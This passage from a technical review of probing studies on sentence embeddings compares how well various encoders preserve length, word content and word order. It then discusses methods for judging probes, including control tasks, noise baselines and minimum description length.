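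The reverse can happen as well. Take an averaged embedding with a norm of 1 and attach one more number, 0.1 if the alphabetically earlier of two chosen words came first and −0.1 if it came second. The cosine between the two orderings is

(1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98

which looks like almost no sensitivity to order, yet a probe needs only the sign of one number to be right every time.

Cosines are also hard to compare between encoders. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) notes that the vectors of many language models lie in a narrow cone, which makes distances less informative. If unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.95 in one model, a shuffled text is unlikely to score much lower against the original. This could partly explain why shuffling changes the vectors of GPT-2 and RoBERTa so little, but we would need to know the typical cosine between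 unrelated texts in each model to check.

An embedding can also be designed to be sensitive to word order. In *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints*, Singh and Agarwal (2026) draw a path through a sentence's word vectors in order and describe its shape with a series of integrals, some of which measure the area the path encloses. Rearranging the words changes the path, and the more disordered the sentence, the further its embedding tended to move. This is closer to a usable record of order than a change in cosine alone, since the distance reflects how much the order has changed. But measuring that distance requires the original for comparison. Testing whether the embedding alone reveals which of two words came first would still require training a probe, preferably on permuted sentences.

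## Which encoders did well, and how much of it came from training?

In their 2018 study, Conneau and colleagues trained the same encoder on several different tasks, so comparing the scores shows fairly directly how each kind of training affects an embedding. The encoder is an LSTM that processes the sentence in both directions and uses max pooling. Its inputs are pretrained word vectors from fastText, a tool similar to word2vec, and these vectors stayed fixed during training. The first row of the table gives the scores for a plain average of the same vectors. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

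| Encoder | Length | Word content (1,000-way) | Bigram shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 66.6 | 91.6 | 50.8 |
| LSTM, untrained | 73.3 | 88.8 | 70.6 |
| LSTM, autoencoder | 99.1 | 17.5 | 71.9 |
| LSTM, English–French translation | 80.1 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| LSTM, next sentence (skip-thought) | 66.0 | 35.7 | 73.8 |
| LSTM, inference | 71.7 | 87.3 | 65.1 |
| LSTM, parsing | 93.3 | 10.3 | 82.1 |

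No encoder came first on more than one test. The autoencoder was best at length, the averages at word content and the parsing encoder at bigram shift. The two encoders with the best length scores had the worst word-content scores.

The parsing encoder's scores fit its training task. Its decoder had to write out the sentence's parse tree as a string of brackets and part-of-speech tags, with one tag for each word, so the output depends on the number of words but doesn't include the words themselves. For "Dikoya is a village in Sri Lanka", the string has a proper noun tag in place of "Dikoya". Training therefore rewards the encoder for recording that a noun is there, but not which one. Recording parts of speech probably helps with bigram shift too, since swapping two words often produces an odd sequence of tags.

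The target language hardly affected the translation encoders' scores. The encoders trained to translate into French, German and Finnish scored within about 2 points of each other on all three tests, although the translations into French were far better than those into Finnish.

The architecture strongly affected how much word content the embeddings retained. After inference training, accuracy on the word content probe was 87.3% for the LSTM with max pooling, but 47.3% for an LSTM that used its last state and 29.2% for a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in a series of layers. All three were about equally good at inference (84% to 85%), so an encoder's accuracy on its training task is a poor guide to how well a probe can identify words from its embeddings.

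The norm, discussed earlier, may not fully explain how well the averages predict length. A linear classifier is poorly suited to measuring a norm, yet it still got 54.8% on length. Full stops could be one reason. If nearly every sentence contains exactly one, the full stop's vector makes up 1/n of the average for a sentence of n tokens, and a linear classifier can detect that share.

### Why is the autoencoder so bad at word content?

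An autoencoder learns to rebuild the sentence, so it is strange that a probe identified the right word only 17.5% of the time. The other two architectures also scored low as autoencoders, at 23.3% for the last-state LSTM and 16.8% for the convolutional network. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the embedding may encode the words in a complex form that their probe can't easily extract.

This could happen if the encoder multiplies each word's vector by a random rotation matrix for its position (M₁ for the first word, M₂ for the second and so on) and adds up the results to get the embedding s, as in the scheme described earlier. To find the fifth word, a decoder can undo M₅ and look for the word that matches best. The right word then stands out by √(d/n) standard deviations of the noise, as in a plain average.

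The probe's task is harder because the word could be in any position, and so could have any of n different forms. A linear classifier can't try the forms one at a time. The simplest option is to compare s with their sum, M₁w + M₂w + … + Mₙw. The right word contributes as much as before, but the noise is √n times as large, so the gap shrinks to √d/n.

For a vector of 1,000 numbers that encodes 20 words, the gap is 7.1 standard deviations for the decoder and 1.6 for the probe. With 1,000 candidates, the decoder picks the right word more than 99.9% of the time and the probe about 6% of the time. A decoder can therefore copy a sentence almost perfectly from a vector on which the probe usually fails.

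This makes the suggestion plausible but doesn't show that the 2018 autoencoder worked this way. Conneau and colleagues reported how well their encoders did at translation, parsing and inference, but not how well the autoencoder copied, so it may simply have lost some of the words. The autoencoder's training may also have contributed, because its text came from proceedings of the European Parliament, where words like "werewolf" and "dagger" must be rare, while the probing sentences come from novels. But this can't be the main reason, because the translation encoders learned from the same kind of text and scored over 50%.

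The choice of probe also matters here. A probe more flexible than logistic regression may not have had enough data to learn a complicated encoding, because there were only about 100 training examples per word.

### How far does an encoder get without training?

The untrained LSTM has random weights, and only its input vectors contain anything learned from text. It still scored 73.3% on length and 88.8% on word content. Translation training raised the length score by 7 points and the bigram-shift score by 3, but lowered the word-content score by 30. Inference training lowered all three. Training added more than 10 points only to the autoencoder's length score and the parsing encoder's length and bigram-shift scores.

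Training made a much bigger difference to the LSTM that used its last state:

| Last-state LSTM | Length | Word content | Bigram shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.7 | 43.8 | 49.8 |
| English–French translation | 83.5 | 55.6 | 62.3 |

This is probably because an untrained LSTM forgets quickly. When the weights are small and random, each gate is about half open, so every new word roughly halves what remains of the earlier ones. After ten more words, about a thousandth is left. Max pooling avoids much of this loss because it takes values from the states at every position, including those just after each word. A last-state encoder has to learn to retain earlier words, which it can do through training.

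In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) studied random encoders in more detail. The simplest multiplies each word vector by a random matrix, expanding it from 300 numbers to 4,096, and then pools the results. They also tried a random LSTM and an echo state network, which is a random recurrent network with weights scaled so that the effect of old input fades gradually. They compared these with InferSent, which learned from labelled inference pairs, and with a version of the original skip-thought encoder.

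| Encoder | Size | Length | Word content | Bigram shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 300 | 60.5 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| Random projection | 4,096 | 64.4 | 97.1 | 49.8 |
| Random LSTM | 4,096 | 72.8 | 94.1 | 55.2 |
| Echo state network | 4,096 | 78.8 | 92.4 | 62.9 |
| InferSent (trained) | 4,096 | 80.6 | 93.5 | 57.3 |
| Skip-thought (trained) | 4,800 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 69.4 |

InferSent was only 1 or 2 points better than the echo state network on length and word content, and it did worse on bigram shift. Skip-thought was clearly better on bigram shift. Across all ten of the 2018 probing tests, Wieting and Kiela found that the trained encoders had their largest advantages on tests that depend on word order. One would expect this, because word vectors already contain a lot of information about individual words but none about how a particular sentence arranges them.

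Training added little on practical tasks either. Across ten tasks, including sentiment, question type and similarity, InferSent averaged 1.7 points better than the best random encoder, and skip-thought averaged 0.4 points worse. Skip-thought used older word vectors, which probably held it back. Wieting and Kiela conclude that much of the power of sentence embeddings comes from the word vectors.

Their results also show how much vector size matters. The random projection scored almost 10 points higher on word content than the plain average, although a random matrix contains no information about language. They therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same size, using the same word vectors and classifier.

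### A doubtful score for the untrained LSTM

The untrained LSTM in Wieting and Kiela's study scored 55.2% on bigram shift, while the one in the 2018 study scored 70.6%. Both were bidirectional and used pretrained word vectors, and Wieting and Kiela's had the larger embedding. The type of probe doesn't explain the gap, since the 2018 encoder still scored 70.3% with logistic regression.

In another of the 2018 tests, a program replaces a noun or verb in some sentences with a different one, and the probe has to tell whether a sentence is intact. The untrained LSTM with max pooling scored 73.3%. Six of the seven trained versions also scored between 73% and 74%, whatever their training task, while the last-state LSTMs scored between 49% and 56%. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7%, about chance. It is hard to see how an encoder with random weights could detect an unsuitable noun, and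 Conneau and colleagues described the untrained encoder's errors as opaque.

One possible cause is padding, the filler added to short sentences so that all sentences in a batch have the same length. Wieting and Kiela note that the original InferSent results came from max pooling that included the padding, and they warn that such details can accidentally favour some encoders. If the 2018 encoders also included it, a sentence's embedding could depend on the other sentences in its batch. This is only a guess, but the bigram-shift scores of the 2018 max-pooling encoders deserve some caution until someone explains the difference. The low word-content scores are less worrying, since the last-state encoders show the same pattern.

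### What happens during training?

Conneau and colleagues also tested the translation and skip-thought encoders after each pass through the training data. Word-content scores kept rising, while length scores fell. For the translation encoders, most of the other scores levelled off early, although the translations continued to improve. Conneau and colleagues think that an encoder tends to retain less information about length as it captures deeper properties of the sentence.

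The untrained encoder scored 88.8% on word content, compared with 58.3% after training on French translation. If the score rose from one pass to the next, it must have dropped sharply near the start of training and then partly recovered. The length score went from 73.3% to 80.1%, so it must have risen early on before it began to fall. For skip-thought, the length score ended up below where it started. Embeddings therefore lose information about length in the later part of training, but not always over training as a whole.

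Large language models seem to behave differently. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes to identify a word's dictionary form from the vector a model computes for that word. For both OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the probes were most accurate on versions of the model saved early in training and tended to be less accurate on later ones. These results are about the vectors of single words, so they don't contradict the 2018 findings, but they are a reason not to expect word content to rise during training in every kind of model.

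### Do high scores go with useful embeddings?

Conneau and colleagues calculated rank correlations between probing scores and performance on practical tasks, using more than 40 embeddings. Word content scores correlated significantly and positively with performance on every task they tried, while length scores correlated significantly and negatively with performance on most of them. They concluded that current tasks don't require very abstract knowledge and that one can do fairly well on them by relying on the words in a sentence.

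That may be true, but the correlations can't establish it. Most of the 40 embeddings come from combining a few architectures with a few training tasks, so they are not independent cases. The autoencoders and parsing encoders could produce both correlations almost by themselves, because they do badly on most practical tasks and have very low word-content scores and very high length scores.

The seven encoders in the first table illustrate this. Their word-content scores have a rank correlation of about 0.7 with their accuracy on the sentiment of movie reviews. Without the autoencoder and the parsing encoder, the correlation drops to 0.1. For a standard test of sentence similarity, it drops from 0.6 to slightly below zero. Seven encoders are far too few to estimate the true correlation, but they show how much it can depend on two encoders with unusual training tasks. Those tasks could harm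 an embedding in many ways besides making its words hard to recover.

Some results are also clear exceptions to the pattern. *SBERT-WK* (2020) tested an embedding called p-mean, which combines several kinds of word vectors into 3,600 numbers. This embedding had the best word-content score in the comparison, 98.9%, and averaged 81.8% on eight classification tasks. Averaging BERT's token vectors scored only 61.1% on word content but averaged 85.1% on the same tasks.

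A better way to test for cause and effect is to change how easily words can be read from the embeddings and see how task performance changes. Wieting and Kiela's random projection comes close to this, raising word content accuracy from 87.5% to 97.1% without any training. Accuracy on question types rose from 81.5% to 88.8%, but sentiment accuracy hardly changed (77.3% to 77.4%) and the sentence similarity score fell from 70.5 to 68.5. However, the projection also made the vectors much larger, which gives a classifier more weights, so these results don't isolate the effect of word content.

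### From layer to layer

A transformer computes new vectors at every layer, so researchers can test for a property at each one. In an early example, *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) applied the 2018 tests to each of BERT's 12 layers, using the vector of the first token, a special marker at the start of the text. It also tested a version of BERT with random weights.

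| Layer | Length | Length, untrained BERT | Word content | Bigram shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9 | 91.9 | 24.9 | 50.3 |
| 4 | 94.2 | 91.9 | 69.8 | 74.4 |
| 9 | 80.1 | 91.2 | 47.9 | 87.0 |
| 12 | 69.5 | 90.9 | 49.1 | 86.4 |

The first token is not a word of the sentence, so all information about the words has to reach it through attention. This probably explains why word content starts low and peaks at layer 4. Bigram shift starts at chance and is close to its maximum by layer 9. Length is easy to decode at first and becomes much harder to decode in the upper layers.

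The untrained network's score for length stays at about 91% at every layer, so training, rather than depth alone, must cause the drop in the trained network. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that the trained network stores more complex information and less about surface features such as length.

Untrained BERT scored almost zero on word content, while the untrained LSTM of 2018 scored 88.8%. The LSTM had pretrained word vectors and the untrained BERT had random ones, but this is unlikely to be the only reason, because random vectors are easy to recognise in an average. Another possible reason is that BERT's first-token vector contains only a faint trace of each of the other words when the attention weights are random.

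The results for large language models are broadly similar. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, tested five models with 32 layers each, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used the last token's vector, the only one in these models that can contain information about the whole text. Length became harder to recover in the higher layers. Word content became much harder to recover after the first few layers, then tended to become easier again, perhaps because predicting the next word again requires information about specific words.

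The timing of these changes followed the vectors' intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent features needed to describe how they vary. Each vector had 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension was in the tens. It peaked partway through every model. The length score began to fall steeply at or shortly before the start of this peak, and the bigram shift score was highest during it. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 in most of the models, but around layer 17 in Meta's OPT, where the length score stayed fairly stable until then. Models therefore seem to lose length information at a particular stage of processing, which they reach at different depths. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, found the same general pattern in OPT and Pythia models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

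The best recent layer-by-layer evidence on models built to produce embeddings comes from Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They trained linear probes to identify a token from its own vector in versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and in two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding and KaLM. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end.

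Embeddings could still depend on wording even when these probes had low accuracy. Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether a sentence's embedding was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The middle layers often failed this test, even though tokens were hardest to identify there. The finished embedding models did almost perfectly when the similarly worded sentence named different things, but they struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation.

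Most encoders build the sentence embedding from the last layer, where surface information is often harder to read. *SBERT-WK* introduced an encoder of the same name that instead combines vectors from the fourth layer upwards. It starts from SBERT, the version of BERT that Reimers and Gurevych trained on labelled sentence pairs. That training had lowered BERT's scores on all three tests, and using more layers brought most of them back up:

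| Encoder | Length | Word content | Bigram shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, averaged token vectors | 84.1 | 61.1 | 88.8 |
| SBERT | 75.6 | 58.9 | 77.9 |
| SBERT-WK | 92.4 | 77.5 | 87.9 |

SBERT-WK needed no further training, so the extra information must already have been in the network. But Reimers and Gurevych had shown that SBERT is much better than averaged BERT vectors at measuring sentence similarity, so an embedding can score lower on the surface tests and still be more useful.

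### The latest comparison

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026), in *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, compared a new encoder with several older ones on eight of the ten tests from 2018. Their encoder combines word vectors step by step, following the sentence's parse tree. They left out bigram shift because swapping words can mislead the parser, which their encoder relies on. These are some of their results for the other two tests:

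| Encoder | Length | Word content |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 59.4 | 86.7 |
| Averaged RoBERTa | 82.1 | 62.6 |
| Averaged Llama | 77.7 | 55.6 |
| SBERT, newer version | 60.4 | 66.2 |
| SimCSE | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| New encoder with GloVe | 95.5 | 44.4 |
| New encoder with Llama | 93.9 | 25.4 |

The newer encoders SBERT and SimCSE, both trained to place similar sentences close together, did about as well on length as a plain average of GloVe vectors and much worse on word content. However, a low word-content score is weak evidence that the vectors have lost information about the words, because embedding inversion has recovered whole passages from the vectors of similar encoders.

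Like the 2018 autoencoder, the new encoder has excellent length scores and poor word content scores. It is also trained on a similar task, regenerating the text of each phrase from the phrase's embedding. This was by far the most important of its six training tasks. Without it, the average score on the other seven tests fell by 9 to 10 points. Training an encoder to reproduce text therefore went along with poor word content scores in two very different architectures.

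Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher treat word content as an outlier and exclude it from their averages for two reasons. Recent language models score much lower on it than older and simpler methods, and a probe with 1,000 possible answers has so many weights that it may overfit, fitting its training examples but doing badly on new ones. Overfitting is a reasonable concern, but the same probe got 86.7% with averaged GloVe vectors, so it can learn the task when the words are easy to read from the embedding. The low scores of recent models do not justify excluding the test, because it is meant to reveal differences between encoders.

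Including word content in the average also changes the ranking. Without it, the new encoder's best version averages 81.9%, ahead of SBERT-WK at 78.4%. With it, SBERT-WK leads with 78.3%, followed by InferSent with 78.0%, skip-thought with 77.7% and the new encoder with 76.8%. Neither average is the correct one, because the choice of tests is arbitrary. The individual scores are more useful for judging which properties an embedding preserves.

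### Same name, different encoder

Skip-thought scores 86.0% on length and 79.6% on word content in the 2026 comparison, but 66.0% and 35.7% in the 2018 study, mainly because the scores are for different encoders. The higher scores are for the original skip-thought model, whose embeddings have 4,800 numbers. Conneau and colleagues trained their own, much smaller version, with 512 units per layer and fixed fastText vectors. They trained it on 30 million sentences instead of 74 million, and only to predict the next sentence, while the original also learned to predict the previous one. Wieting and Kiela's results support this explanation, since they also tested the original design and got 79.9% on both tests.

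The probes differ too. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher describe a probe with 100 hidden units, but their scores for skip-thought, InferSent and SBERT-WK exactly match those in *SBERT-WK*, which used 50. They apparently took these scores from the earlier paper, so even their own comparison mixes results from different probes.

Skip-thought's word-content score of 79.7% in the 2016 study also can't be compared directly with its scores in 2020 and 2026, though they are almost the same. The 2016 score is from the paired test, where guessing gives 50%, while the later scores are for picking one word out of 1,000.

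Scores can differ between papers even when there is no sentence encoder to train. For averaged GloVe vectors, the length score is 71.8% in *SBERT-WK*, 60.5% in Wieting and Kiela's study and 59.4% in the 2026 comparison. This 12-point spread is larger than many of the differences these papers report between encoders.

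## Does a high score credit the vector or the classifier?

A probe's score depends on what the vector contains and on what the probe can learn. A linear probe may miss a property that the encoder stores in a complicated form, which is one explanation for the autoencoder's poor word-content scores. But if every sentence has its own vector, a large network with plenty of training data could in principle learn to reconstruct the sentence and then work out the answer from the words. It would do well on almost any question about the sentence, so its score would be very weak evidence of how the encoder arranges information.

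### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They tested vectors for single words instead of sentences. Their probe takes the vector that ELMo, an LSTM language model, computes for one word in a sentence, and predicts the word's part of speech from 45 tags. A probe could do this by memorising that "walk" is a verb and "palace" is a noun, even if the encoder had recorded nothing about grammar.

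In the control task, a program gives each distinct word a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word occurs, so "palace" might always count as a past-tense verb. The encoder can't have recorded these tags, and the probe has to memorise them word by word. Memorising helps on the test sentences too, because most of their words also occur in training. Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

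With vectors from ELMo's first layer, the results were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real tags, but far better at memorising arbitrary ones. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it scored slightly higher with arbitrary rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

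Adi and colleagues relied on dropout to keep their probes from memorising. Hewitt and Liang tried dropout rates from 20% to 80% and found that it did not reliably make probes with hidden layers more selective. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and a penalty on large weights worked better, at least for some settings.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between encoders. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe predict the tag. The probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors (96.3%) as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

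The recipe is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tags in the same way.

### What would a fair control be for length, words and order?

The control task relies on words recurring, but sentences almost never recur. If we gave every sentence a random length label, a probe could memorise the labels of the training sentences, but this wouldn't help it label new ones. Every probe would therefore score at chance on the control, so selectivity would just be accuracy minus the baseline.

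We could instead assign the random labels by something that recurs, such as exact word count, so that all 12-word sentences might get answer 3 and all 13-word sentences answer 7. But a probe could do well on this control only if the vector recorded length very precisely. High control accuracy would then be strong evidence that the vector encodes length, yet it would lower the selectivity.

On the 1,000-way word-content test, selectivity would be zero for every encoder and every probe, apart from random variation in training. The test's answers are already arbitrary labels for words, so shuffling the labels gives the same task under different names.

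A control for the paired form could assign each word a random yes or no answer that stays the same for every sentence. A large probe could probably memorise most of these answers from the word vectors. If it scored 95% on this control and 80% on the real test, its selectivity would be negative. But memorised answers can't explain the 80% if the word alone doesn't help predict the real answer, as Ettinger and colleagues found for their version of the test.

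Word order comes closest to the original case. A control could assign every word a random number and make the answer yes if the first word of the pair has the higher one. This resembles the shortcut available in English, where some words tend to come before others. The control would show how well a probe can learn such preferences, but not how much they help in English. Permuting the sentences or removing the sentence vector measures that more directly.

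So random labels are not much use for these tests, and changing the vectors makes more sense. The simplest way is to keep the real labels and replace the vectors with random ones of the same size and spread, as *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) does. However, random vectors contain no information about the test examples, so the probe can learn only which answers are common. This gives a baseline but is little help in judging the probe's capacity.

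In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) randomised either the direction or the norm of each sentence vector to remove the information it held. They left the other unchanged and retrained the probe 50 times for each condition. These are their results for averaged GloVe vectors on the 2018 tests, measured by AUC (the area under the ROC curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe gets | Length | Word content | Bigram shift |
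|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 0.948 | 0.997 | 0.502 |
| Original direction, random norm | 0.938 | 0.994 | 0.503 |
| Random direction, original norm | 0.548 | 0.504 | 0.499 |
| Both random | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

This bears on the 2016 finding that longer sentences have average vectors with smaller norms. The norm contains some information about length, since 0.548 is clearly above chance, but nearly all the length information the probe used was also available from the direction. The norm may be more informative than 0.548 suggests, because the probe had to compute it from 300 otherwise random numbers, and a small network may not do this well. Giving the probe the norm as a single number would be a fairer test.

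### Fitting the control to the shortcut

A control can also target one particular shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) give a good recent example in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which studies the internal states of language models, not sentence embeddings. They had the models write out their reasoning step by step, then copied the state at each token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it now answered correctly. They then trained linear probes to predict from the state alone whether the answer would be correct.

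States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones. A probe could therefore estimate how far along a state is and guess from that. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to check:

- For the origin control, all states at the same position get one random label. A probe can solve this only by working out the position.
- For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Every position keeps its true success rate, but nothing else about a state helps to predict its label.

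For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. Position alone therefore raised AUC about 0.05 above chance, far too little to explain the real probes' average. The real probes scored higher than the within-position control on every task for this model and for Qwen 2.5 7B, though by only 0.04 on one task.

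The same method would work for the length test. Suppose we suspect that a probe estimates length from the number of commas. We could shuffle the length labels among sentences with the same number of commas, separately for training and test data, and retrain the probe. It could still learn that sentences with more commas tend to be longer, but nothing else about length. The drop from the original score would be the part that commas can't explain. For word order, we could shuffle the answers among examples with the same two words, but most pairs are too rare for this to work well.

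### When two controls disagree

Selectivity is supposed to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Running the probe on an untrained network is another way to measure this. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used both methods on the same probes and got opposite rankings.

One study compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. Instead, GPT-2 is given a sentence and one of its words, and has to produce that word's part-of-speech tag as the next token. Training adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the text, leaving the model's weights fixed. All figures are percentages except selectivity, which is in points.

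| Method | Real tags | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 40.8 |

On the random network, prompting barely beat always giving the most common tag (12.6%), so it seems to learn the least by itself, but it ranks last of the three on selectivity.

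To find out why, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the random network. Control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the probe with hidden layers, and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe. It would have stayed the same if it depended only on the probe. The trained network evidently makes each word easier to identify, which helps the probe memorise the word's random tag. Selectivity therefore reflects both the probe and the vectors, and a low value doesn't prove that the probe was responsible for the score.

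The random network is not a neutral test either. A prefix works by steering the model's computations, and a model with random weights may be impossible to steer, which Li and colleagues consider a possible explanation. Prompting could then fail on the random network without being any less able to learn a task from a trained one.

### Can a vector contain more than its sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole idea of restricting the probe. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which is the amount by which the vector reduces our uncertainty about the label:

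I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label, R is the vector, H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before we have the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we have it, both in bits. With six equally common length ranges, for example, H(T) is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If the vector fully determines the label, H(T | R) is zero and the mutual information is about 2.6 bits.

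A probe gives an estimate of H(T | R) that is, on average, never too low, because an imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty. The best probe therefore gives the most accurate estimate, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that extracts a property and one that learns the task. They also question why memorising should count against a probe, since people learn much of a language, including its vocabulary, by memorising. The ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from training, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising these tags.

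Their argument also implies that if an encoder gives each sentence its own vector, a perfect probe would measure only how well the text determines the label. The vector contains exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, because the encoder computes it from the sentence alone and one could in principle identify the sentence from it. The text completely determines length, word content and word order, so a perfect probe would score 100% on all three tests with any such encoder, even one with random weights.

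The assumption that each sentence has a unique vector fails for averaged word vectors. Averaging gives the same vector for every order of the words, so the order is missing from the vector itself.

When sparse recovery works, it also finds the weight of each word in the average. A word that occurs once has a weight of 1 divided by the sentence length, so its weight gives the exact length. But the 2016 probes put at most 65% of these sentences in the right length range. Their scores reflect how hard length is to extract much more than how much information about it the vectors contain.

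Pimentel and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared part-of-speech information in BERT and fastText vectors for eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less, because BERT's vector for a word in context also identifies the word. But in six languages the estimate for BERT was lower, by as much as 4.2% of the total uncertainty in Turkish. They had trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best, and they attribute the gap to limited training data. If even these probes fall short of the theoretical value, in practice a probe always measures ease of extraction to some extent.

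They accept that an encoder might be useful because it makes information easier to extract, and recommend that researchers work on measuring ease of extraction. They add that counting a probe's layers is not enough, because a network with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is large enough.

### Measuring how easy the extraction is

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose one such measure. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier it is to predict the labels from the vectors, the fewer bits she needs.

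In the version that is easier to run, called the online code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the type of probe and how to train it. Then:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any prediction, at a cost of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible answers.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice sends the next portion using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot.
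4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the amount of data each time, until Bob has all the labels.

The description length is the total number of bits:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion and the sum runs over all later examples, each predicted by the probe that Alice and Bob had at that point. Nobody actually has to send anything, because a researcher can calculate the cost from the probe's probabilities.

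Suppose two encoders reach the same final accuracy on a length test with 100,000 sentences and six ranges. With one encoder, the probe learns the rule from the first 100 examples, and each later label takes half a bit to encode, for a total of about 50,000 bits. With the other, the probe predicts nothing useful until it has seen 50,000 examples, and each label after that takes half a bit. The total is then about 154,000 bits, roughly three times as many for the same accuracy.

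Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. A simple rule needs few weights, so this code measures how complicated a probe has to be, while the online code measures how much data it needs. The two codes gave similar results, although earlier work on images had found the variational code much less efficient. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still uses this kind of probing, cites that earlier finding as an argument for the online code.

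They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. The code lengths are in kilobits, for the online code. Without any predictions, the labels would take more than 5,000 kilobits to encode.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
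| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Voita and Titov found higher accuracy on random tags in eight of the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, while the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. They call the accuracies wrong, which seems a little unfair. Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence, which is enough to determine its random tag, but not whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. The accuracies correctly show what a probe can eventually predict, and the code lengths also reflect how hard that accuracy is to reach.

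Description length was also more stable than accuracy. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy changed with the random seed used to train the probe, but their ranking by description length did not. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In another test, where the probe had to name the type of a phrase, accuracy was 86.4% with the trained network and 77.6% with random weights, but the description length in bits was almost twice as long with random weights.

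Voita and Titov tested description length on labels for words and phrases, so its effect on the comparisons of whole-sentence embeddings is still unknown. It might help explain why random encoders did well in Wieting and Kiela's study. Description length still depends on the choice of probe, and a long code could mean either that the information is absent or that it is just hard to extract.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends using the simplest probe that works, reporting control tasks, comparing with random vectors, considering description length, and repeating the experiment with different seeds and data splits. The preference for simple probes goes against the conclusion of Pimentel and colleagues, but the two recommendations serve different aims. The strongest probe is best for finding any trace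 of a property, while a simple one suits the practical question that Adi and colleagues had in mind.

### Do other classifiers, data sizes and languages give the same ranking?

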